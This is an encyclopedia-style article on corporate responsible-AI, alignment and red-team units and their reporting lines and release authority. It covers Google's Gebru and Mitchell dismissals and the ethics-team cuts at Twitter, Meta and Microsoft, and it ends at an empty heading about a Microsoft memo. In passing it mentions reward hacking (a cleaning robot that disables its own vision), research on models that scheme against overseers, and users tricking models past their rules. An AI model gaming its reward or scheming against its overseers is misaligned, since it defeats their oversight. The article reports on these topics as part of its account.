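# Corporate responsible-AI teams and their place between AI ethics and AI safety

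## What responsible-AI teams and alignment teams do inside a company

Responsible-AI teams have the job of studying and limiting the ethical and social effects of their company's artificial intelligence. They measure how a product treats different groups of users, advise the engineers who build it, audit it and write internal rules. Many companies with these teams also have safety teams, which work on severe or catastrophic risks. An alignment team is a safety team that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Ethics and alignment work grew out of different research traditions, sometimes inside one laboratory. Since 2020, whenever a company has dismissed a member of one of these teams or closed a team, outsiders have taken it as a sign of what the company cares about.

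### The terms

AI ethics is work on the harm AI does to people and society now, such as bias, bad labour conditions, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety is work on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control, especially with very capable systems. Silva (2026) used nearly the same division in *Whose Safety?* to classify about 69,000 conference papers. Silva put discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under ethics, and misalignment, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction under safety.

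*Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some writers count alignment as a third camp and others as a branch of ethics or of safety, presumably because making a machine respect human values sounds like a task for both. In companies that employ alignment teams, alignment belongs to safety, and the teams have the narrower task of making the system do what its developers meant.

Alignment and ethics researchers explain failures differently. Suppose a lending model turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood. An alignment researcher would look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher would ask whose lending history supplied the data, who chose the objective and whether the applicants can appeal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe this as a contrast between control and justice. They mapped co-authorship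 across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The boundary is less clean than that figure suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Conference authors are also only a rough stand-in for company staff.

Companies tend to prefer the label "responsible AI" for the ethics side of this work. In *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* (Lynch, 2022), Cansu Canca and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, two specialists at Northeastern University, object that "ethical AI" suggests a machine with moral agency, whereas the law already extends responsibility to institutions. Companies also have commercial reasons. According to Ohio State University's *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*, they take up the subject largely to keep the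 trust of customers and employees and to get ahead of regulation, and they want to look like responsible stewards of people's data. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, that talk of "safety" misleads because AI is not inherently unsafe. A good part of the appeal of "responsible AI" is probably that it commits a company to a way of working without conceding that its product is unethical or dangerous.

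### Where the teams came from

Both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). An early meeting point on the ethics side was a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, first held in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of its founders, recalled that colleagues found the topic silly because they assumed humans were biased and algorithms were not. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how that attitude changed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, made more false predictions of reoffending about Black people than about white people. The software's maker disputed the analysis. In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades,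 which showed that face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and others recognised the gender of white men almost perfectly but did very badly with Black women.

Employees also put pressure on companies. In 2018 Google staff campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and more than 1,000 researchers signed a letter urging the company to withdraw. Google said it would not renew the contract and published seven AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons and surveillance but allowed other defence work. Microsoft published six vaguer principles. Both companies began to review cloud-computing deals for ethical problems, and they needed staff to put the principles into practice.

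Responsible-AI work was often thinly staffed. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Fourteen of them worked on their initiatives alone, and eleven did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model already on its way to release.

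Alignment teams come from a different tradition. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could bring about catastrophe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) recast this concern as a set of engineering problems. They thought extreme scenarios invited needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed learning systems. In their main example, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, a failure known as reward hacking. It may also knock over a vase to cross the room faster. The other problems were how to supervise a system when frequent human feedback is impractical, how to let it experiment safely, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike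 those it was trained in.

Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, then Google's most prominent AI laboratory, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credited Google Brain researchers with leading the paper. On Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as part of being "a responsible steward" of a new technology. Companies would use much the same language for ethics. Barely two weeks earlier, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, DeepMind, another Google laboratory, had announced work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems.

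In late 2017 Margaret Mitchell founded the Ethical AI group, which Gebru later joined as co-leader, so Google Brain housed both kinds of researcher within about eighteen months. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but they called accidents "another class of problem", and AI companies have largely organised their teams along that division since. Dario Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which describes itself as having begun as a safety research laboratory.

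### Six kinds of unit

Some of these employees sit in a central team, which stands outside the product groups and serves or checks all of them. Others are embedded staff, who work inside a product group and report to its managers. Companies have built at least six kinds of unit. Google's Ethical AI group published research. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI that writes rules, and until March 2023 it also had an ethics and society team that helped designers apply them, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results before a release. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an Alignment group, which studies the risks of models, and a Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do. The stress tests include dangerous-capability testing, which checks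 whether a model could help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind of unit, and individual companies depart from it.

| Kind of unit | Reports to | Free to publish? | Release authority | Success, as a manager sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group that publishes | Head of a research laboratory | Largely, after internal review | None | Papers, reputation, tools that product groups adopt |
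| Office that writes rules | Usually a legal or policy executive | Principles yes, findings rarely | Indirect, through rules that others apply | Clear rules and no trouble with regulators |
| Body that reviews projects | Senior executives or the board | Rarely | Anything from advice to a binding halt | Prompt decisions, no scandal afterwards |
| Team that works with designers | An executive who also answers for products | Toolkits yes, findings about products rarely | None | Products that ship on time with fewer complaints |
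| Alignment research group | Head of research or of safety | Often | Rarely its own | Papers, and models that behave as intended |
| Group that tests for dangerous capabilities | Head of safety, or a founder | Summaries, without sensitive detail | Rarely its own, though its results can hold up a launch | A clear verdict before the launch date |

### Why these features matter more than the name

An outsider can learn little about a team's work from its title. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has a "Safety Center" that handles immediate product problems such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules, while OpenAI's safety staff include people who study whether models scheme against their overseers. Ethics staff work under titles such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" or "trust and safety". When advice from any of these teams would delay a launch, the outcome depends on whether the team's manager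 is in a position to agree, whether anyone outside the company will hear of the dispute, whether the team must approve the launch, and whether it can keep its budget after a year in which nothing visibly went wrong.

A team's reporting line determines who hears its objections and what else that person has to deliver. The vice-president over Microsoft's ethics and society team told its members that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, according to a recording that Platformer obtained. The team's objections therefore went to someone under orders to ship. The leaders of Google's Ethical AI group reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher whom they regarded as an ally, and Simonite found their work more independent than that of Google teams with closer ties to the business. Safety units also have different reporting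 lines. In March 2026 Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team, its Societal Impacts team and its economists in one institute under a co-founder, Jack Clark, with a mandate to report publicly on what they learn. At OpenAI the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement report to the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) attributes that description to a spokesperson, who denied that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, the unit in charge of testing for such risks.

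Freedom to publish gives a team an audience that its managers do not control, but it also tends to lead to disputes. Google's managers held up the company's first paper on fairness for months while they debated whether to enter the subject. Mitchell had repeated meetings with lawyers over a paper on detecting smiles. Findings about a product on sale can embarrass the seller and, as Platformer points out, surface in a lawsuit. Findings about dangerous capabilities have a different mix of drawbacks. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described models at or near undergraduate level in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biology, but below the company's threshold for substantially higher risk. Such a report both warns the public and advertises the model, though some of the detail has to stay secret.

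Few responsible-AI or alignment teams have release authority, the formal power to delay, change or stop a launch. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found that outsiders could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power, because it can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had used its authority to delay some releases, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026).

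A team without such power can still delay a launch if company rules tie the decision to its findings. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises one set of such rules, from December 2023, in which OpenAI limited deployment according to a model's level of catastrophic risk. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days while its red team tried to determine whether the model could help terrorists make biological weapons, according to a TIME account relayed in Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*. Ethics findings are seldom tied to launch decisions in this way. Silva observes that most of the safety frameworks AI developers publish contain no trigger for discriminatory harm, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions.

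Ethics staff with no formal role in product decisions have to rely on persuasion. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 26 professionals from eight technology companies. One interviewee recalled a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. The paper calls the usual result decoupling, a term from organisational theory for a gap between an organisation's official commitments and its daily practice.

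Last, managers reward what they can measure. Most of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed had no metric that captured the effect of their work, and those inside product teams had to translate it into clicks, new users or customer turnover. Such figures don't show harms that were prevented. Alignment researchers can justify their work more easily, because a model that does what its developers intended is usually also a better product. Capability testers can report a result and compare it with a threshold. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff made the most progress when they presented a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, but that approach leaves out harms that involve neither.

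Layoffs are therefore hard to interpret. A company that closes an ethics team and keeps an alignment team may value alignment work more, or it may be cutting a unit that had no product, no veto and no output its managers could count. One explanation for how companies treat these teams is that they favour safety research over ethics research, which fits Silva's wider argument that the safety agenda has come to overshadow ethics. Another is that product deadlines override both. Supporters of this view can point to OpenAI, which disbanded its teams for "AGI readiness" (preparing for AI that matches human abilities in general) and "mission alignment", as CTech reported in August 2026. A third explanation, which Microsoft's vice-president gave to the ethics and society team, is that the work is moving from the central team to the groups that build the products.

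## Google and the leaders of its Ethical AI group, 2020–2023

Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI group within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020, after managers ordered her to withdraw a paper about large language models, programs that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 the company dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of its network. The order of events is unusually clear because employees leaked many emails and recordings. It is harder to establish the motives, or what the case shows about how companies rank ethics against safety.

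### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research, without new experiments, to ask whether language models could become too big. One concern was the carbon emitted by training. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They argued that the people who would suffer most from climate change often gain little from such models. For example, the sea may cover the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

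"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about training data. A larger sample of the internet is not necessarily more representative. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filters can make the sample narrower still. One method discards any page that contains a word from a list of about 400 obscenities, which also removes much of what LGBTQ people write for one another. Nobody can say what a dataset contains once it grows beyond a certain size, so the paper recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

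"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a language model learns only the form of language, not its meaning. A high score on a comprehension test may therefore tell researchers little, and working to raise the score takes effort away from other approaches. The model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to their probabilities, but readers are used to assuming that somebody meant what they read. They may absorb stereotypes from the text or trust a fluent mistranslation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them".

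Several of these points concerned Google's business. BERT, a language model that Google developed in 2018, helped run its search engine, and Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, wrote that such models were involved in almost every English query. The paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, compared the energy used in one training run with that of a flight across America, and warned that biased models could distort search results. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, wrote that Google designed BERT to run best on its own processors, which it rented to cloud customers.

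Little of the criticism was new, though. Kahn pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had discussed bias and energy use at some length and won a prize at a leading conference. The blogger who wrote Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* thought the published version so bland that it was hard to see how it could have hurt Google. The paper also had input from outside the circle of ethicists, and its acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, for his comments.

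### From approval to departure

Senior people at Google knew about the paper early. In October 2020 Jeff Dean, head of the research division, wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help other teams make their language software consistent with the company's AI principles. She told him about the draft, and he answered that he would learn from reading it. According to Simonite, she also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review panel, who asked for a copy. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. The authors sent it to a conference on fairness and technology.

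The week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president two levels above Gebru, called her to a video meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia gave her until 27 November to retract the paper or remove her name and several colleagues' names from it. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

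Kacholia then sent Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the list included complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. It contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would either withdraw it or remove Google's name.

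The next day Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later research. Otherwise, she would leave the company once she had made sure that her team could cope.

The other email went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. The full text, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, is mostly about discrimination. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because no leader ever faced consequences for ignoring them. She wrote that only about 14% of that year's recruits seemed to be women. She described the handling of her paper as silencing and advised her colleagues to seek outside pressure, for instance from members of Congress.

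Kacholia replied on 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, and rejected the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the message to the mailing list were inappropriate for a Google manager. Google cut off Gebru's email account and said it was accepting her resignation.

### The two accounts

Dean gave Google's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had given one day's notice of their deadline when the rules required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. A team from several departments then found that it fell below Google's standard, he wrote, because it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later work on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without covering recent methods for reducing it.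 According to Dean, Gebru responded with conditions, including that she be told the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". He said that Google respected that decision. He also regretted that hundreds of employees had received a message from her telling them to stop work on diversity programmes. Google later told Simonite that managers had been so guarded about the reviewers' comments because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

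The complaint about procedure is weak. According to Vice, the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change published data showing that most internal approvals came just before a paper's deadline and 41% came after it. Dean himself acknowledged that somebody had approved the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, who recalled that reviewers had always checked his work for sensitive material and never for the quality of its literature review.

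Dean's scientific criticism was stronger, though narrow. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, which the authors judged insufficient. But at a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean complained of data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He probably meant the 284-tonne estimate, which he and colleagues calculated was 88 times too high in a paper published that April. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source.

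An error of that size deserved a correction, and authors usually make corrections during review. Gebru had asked how to revise the paper, but her managers did not take up the offer. They would have let it appear unchanged as long as nobody at Google signed it, which suggests that they cared more about the company's association with the argument than about its accuracy. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Seven people had written it, five of them at Google, as Dean's email and the author list in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021) confirm. Three of the Google authors took their names off the published version, and Mitchell appeared on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

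Gebru describes her departure as a firing that involved both censorship and discrimination. A week after she left, she suggested to VentureBeat that Google might be sensitive about BERT and want to censor anything about it. She also said that the paper might have been "an excuse". Part of her evidence of discrimination is the review itself. In her email to the mailing list, she asked whether anyone else had ever received comments on a paper through a confidential document to the human resources department.

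Simonite recounts the rest of Gebru's evidence, a history of conflict. Soon after joining in 2018, Gebru criticised the lack of senior women at Google Brain, and she and Mitchell complained to Dean about their own pay grades and promotions. Later she and another woman warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the man left, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own counsel. In the summer of 2020, Gebru rebuked colleagues on a mailing list for ignoring her warning about racist output from a new text generator. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided technical subjects for fear of an argument about race and gender.

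Managers may have punished Gebru, a Black woman, for her complaints about discrimination, or they may have taken the chance to be rid of a colleague they found difficult. Both explanations may be partly true. Simonite also heard a third, that other responsible-AI teams with closer ties to the product groups thought Gebru's team was intruding on their territory. In September 2020, about 40 employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. According to a Language Log post, however, Simonite seemed to have relied mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side of the story.

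### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell stayed on and criticised Google in public. According to Simonite's sources, she ran an automated script over her corporate email to retrieve notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. It said this was because its security systems had detected an account copying "thousands of files" and sharing them with several external accounts (Kahn 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*).

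Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company told Axios that a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell replied on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. When Google had earlier suspended her access, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, said it was concerned about retaliation (Kahn, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, 2021).

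The two sides' accounts can both be true, because an employee can break a rule about confidential data in order to document discrimination, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against a critic. Google did not identify the documents in its statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have fired another employee for the same thing. Mitchell's dismissal is weaker evidence of censorship than Gebru's departure, because Google's stated reason was not a piece of research, and Mitchell defended her motives in her reply without denying that she had moved files.

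### Protest, apology and reorganisation

Google employees and outside researchers signed an open letter supporting Gebru. They asked the managers who had rejected the paper to explain their decision, and asked Google Research to commit to academic freedom. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, counted more than 1,400 signatures on 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google. By late January there were close to 6,000, including 2,700 employees, roughly 2% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet. AIWI, an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, gives a total of about 7,000.

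Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in a memo to all staff on 9 December that he was sorry Gebru's departure had led some employees to "question their place at Google", and promised to examine what had happened. He called the departure neither a firing nor a resignation, CBS News noted. Gebru responded in Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) that Pichai regretted how the episode had turned out, not what the company had done to her. A week later, her former team demanded an apology, her reinstatement and the removal of Kacholia from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote of Kacholia in a letter that Fortune (2020) quoted.

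The inquiry ended on 19 February 2021, the day Google fired Mitchell. The company declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). NDTV reported that Dean apologised to staff for a lack of sensitivity, but not to Gebru directly. According to KTVZ, he also announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, more people would work on keeping employees, and the performance reviews of vice-presidents and their superiors would take account of diversity. The last change partly addressed Gebru's complaint in her email that leaders did not answer for their record on diversity. None of the changes gave ethics researchers more say over products.

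A day earlier Google had put Croak in charge of its responsible-AI work. Her ten teams included the one that Gebru and Mitchell had led. Grant and Bass (2021) reported that she would answer to Dean, so the group remained under the executive who had defended the order to withdraw the paper. Croak told staff that repairing relations would take time and asked them to hold her "fully responsible" for it. Google said that hundreds of its employees worked on responsible AI and that it would expand the teams. It reorganised this work again in 2024 and 2026.

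Bengio lost his role as the group's manager in the reorganisation, according to Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team whose comments Engadget reported in *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Bengio resigned that spring after 14 years at Google and went to Apple. Hanna left in February 2022 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent organisation that Gebru had founded two months earlier. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show that Google could police itself. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI.

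### How Google reviewed research

Google had tightened its control over researchers' papers months before Gebru left. Three employees told Reuters that the change came in June 2020, and Insurance Journal carried the Reuters investigation as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis, categories of race or gender, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this procedure.

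The investigation found three papers whose authors had been pressed to portray Google's technology more favourably. One discussed how to align recommender systems, such as YouTube's, with human values. A senior manager told its authors to "strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version says that these systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity, and it leaves out YouTube. A paper on translation was revised to soften a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

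The remaining paper, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. In February 2021 Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues that Google's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in the paper, and had required the authors to delete references to Google's technology. Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It told Reuters that it had no objection to the subject, and had edited the paper thoroughly because it found some legal terms used inaccurately. That may account for some of the edits, but it does not explain the removal of "dangers", which is not a legal term.

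Carlini's paper was about privacy and security, and the recommender paper addressed a question from alignment research. Google's reviewers toned down both. Like Gebru's paper, both papers criticized a kind of technology that Google sold or relied on, and one employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Three leaked cases are a small sample, but they suggest that Google was protecting its products from criticism of any kind. That would explain its actions without assuming that it preferred safety research to ethics research.

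The company then revised the procedure. At the staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Executives promised to introduce a questionnaire by the middle of the year that would sort projects by risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with self-critical research. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The new rules probably made it easier for most researchers to publish, but harder to publish a paper like Gebru's.

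### Two later dismissals

In 2022 Google fired two more researchers whom commentators often mention alongside Gebru and Mitchell. One was Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the responsible-AI organisation whose job was to test whether a chatbot called LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient. Google suspended him in June for breaching confidentiality, and the Washington Post published his claim the same month. In July the company fired him for breaking its employment and data security rules and called the claim "wholly unfounded".

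Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell, but otherwise the cases have little in common. Google was not blocking a research paper by Lemoine, his dispute was about the moral status of a machine rather than harm to people, and few researchers outside the company agreed with him. Bender and colleagues had warned a year earlier that people would mistake fluent text for the words of someone with intentions.

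Satrajit Chatterjee's case is a closer parallel, since he too lost his job after a paper critical of Google's technology failed internal review. In 2021 *Nature* published a paper by Google researchers on using AI to lay out the components of computer chips. Chatterjee, a researcher at the company, wrote a rebuttal with several colleagues. Google refused to let them publish it, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and dismissed him in March 2022. The company said it had acted "with cause" but did not elaborate, and Chatterjee later sued. He did not work on ethics, and the dispute was about whether a technical result was correct, so his case is evidence about freedom to publish in a corporate laboratory but not about how Google ranks ethics and safety.

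### What the documents establish

Gebru's email to the mailing list and Dean's email to staff are public in full. Parts of Kacholia's message ending Gebru's employment are also public because Gebru quoted them on Twitter, as CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) recounts. Both sides describe Gebru's conditions in similar terms. Together, these sources establish that Google ordered the withdrawal of a paper it had approved, that Gebru made her future at the company depend on an explanation, and that Google ended her employment before they had agreed on a departure date.

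Whether Gebru resigned or was fired is partly a legal question. Vice cites a California rule that if a worker gives notice for a certain date and the employer dismisses them immediately, the employer has fired them. The rule fits her case imperfectly, because she had offered to work out a date but had not named one. But Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation, and Kacholia justified the haste by citing Gebru's conduct, which is a reason to dismiss someone, not to accept their notice. "Firing" describes what happened on 2 December better than "resignation", even though Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving.

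Other parts of the story depend on one party's word. Only Gebru has described the video meeting with Kacholia and the objections Bengio read to her, and Google alone has seen the evidence for its statement about Mitchell's files. Simonite could not find out who decided to suppress the paper or why, so the commercial motive remains an inference from Google's use of BERT in its search engine and from the edits to other papers. The claim of discrimination rests on what Gebru and Mitchell have said about their treatment. Google's inquiry may have tested that claim, but the company did not release the findings.

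## The ethics teams cut at Twitter, Meta and Microsoft, 2022–2023

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Twitter, Meta and Microsoft closed four whole teams that worked on the ethics of their products, whereas the disputes at Google were about individuals. The closures may be weak evidence of how the companies valued ethics work, because all three laid off thousands of other employees in the same period and many members of the closed teams kept a job at the same company.

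### Twitter

Twitter set up its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta) in 2021 to audit its algorithms for unintended harm and bias. Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led the team. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter had sought out researchers who openly criticised the effects of big technology companies on society. Chowdhury launched a competition that invited outsiders to find bias in an algorithm, and the team's research led Twitter to drop an automatic image-cropping tool. Members also studied why the platform's algorithms amplified some posts more than others, and how to give users more choice over what the algorithms showed them.

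Members of Twitter's ethics team expected to lose their jobs if Elon Musk bought the company. Six former employees told Wired that they had hurried to publish internal studies on disinformation and AI ethics before the sale, Business Insider reported. One said the team wanted proof that the work existed. Some of the research concerned political bias and could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints unfairly, according to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023).

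Musk completed the purchase in late October 2022, and the layoffs began on the evening of Thursday 3 November. In an unsigned email to all staff, Twitter said the layoffs were an effort to put the company on "a healthy path". Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show she had lost access to her work email. Kristian Lum, another member of the team, wrote that Twitter had let go of everyone "minus one". Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members but did not give the team's full size. Twitter did not answer Gizmodo's questions about whether the team's work would continue.

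Chowdhury later took up a fellowship at Harvard. She told Wired that many people mistook the work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

### Meta

Meta closed two teams with similar names. One was the Responsible Innovation team, which Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, set up in 2018 to help product groups notice and deal with potential harm to society. Its members consulted privacy specialists, academics and users about new products and about changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The team had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts, according to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*.

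The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. The company had recently announced its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to expect smaller teams. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would find other roles for most members, but it did not guarantee everyone a job. In March 2023 it told Bove that most of the former members still worked at the company and had joined product teams.

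Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019. The team looked for problems in how the company built AI, such as training models on information that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. In 2022 Meta moved the team's members closer to the groups that design products, and in 2023 it laid some of them off, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. In March 2023 the team's director, Esteban Arcaute, told Bove that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

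Eight months later Meta split up the rest of the team. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and others to AI infrastructure, according to a report by The Information summarised in Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta said they would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. According to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill presented the change as a way to prepare for future demand. Meta wanted to put more resources into generative AI, so the move may have brought the former members closer to important decisions. They presumably also now answered to the people whose work they had been checking.

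### Microsoft

Microsoft's ethics and society team is the best documented of the four, mainly because employees gave Platformer a recording and an internal memo. The team peaked in 2020 at about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call to help designers apply the company's principles, in which product teams imagined the harm a planned feature might do. By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into all its products.

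In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. In a recorded meeting afterwards, John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge of the team, said he was moving most of its members elsewhere because of the pressure to ship OpenAI's models. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products had already done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, adding that the pressures had not changed. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" towards work inside the product groups and would not disappear.

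Most people who left the team in the reorganisation moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed told Platformer they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery called them to an online meeting for a "business critical update" and told them Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Microsoft stressed in its reply that the cut affected fewer than ten members of the team, while hundreds of people across the company worked on responsible AI, according to a statement reproduced in Battelle Media's *AI Sausage-Making and Unconsidered Consequences* (2023). Some former members held key posts in its Office of Responsible AI, which survived, or in a newer team attached to the engineers who run the service that sells OpenAI's models to cloud customers. The figure of fewer than ten is accurate for March 2023, but it leaves out the team's earlier decline from 30 to seven, which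 accounted for most of its losses.

### The memo on Bing Image Creator

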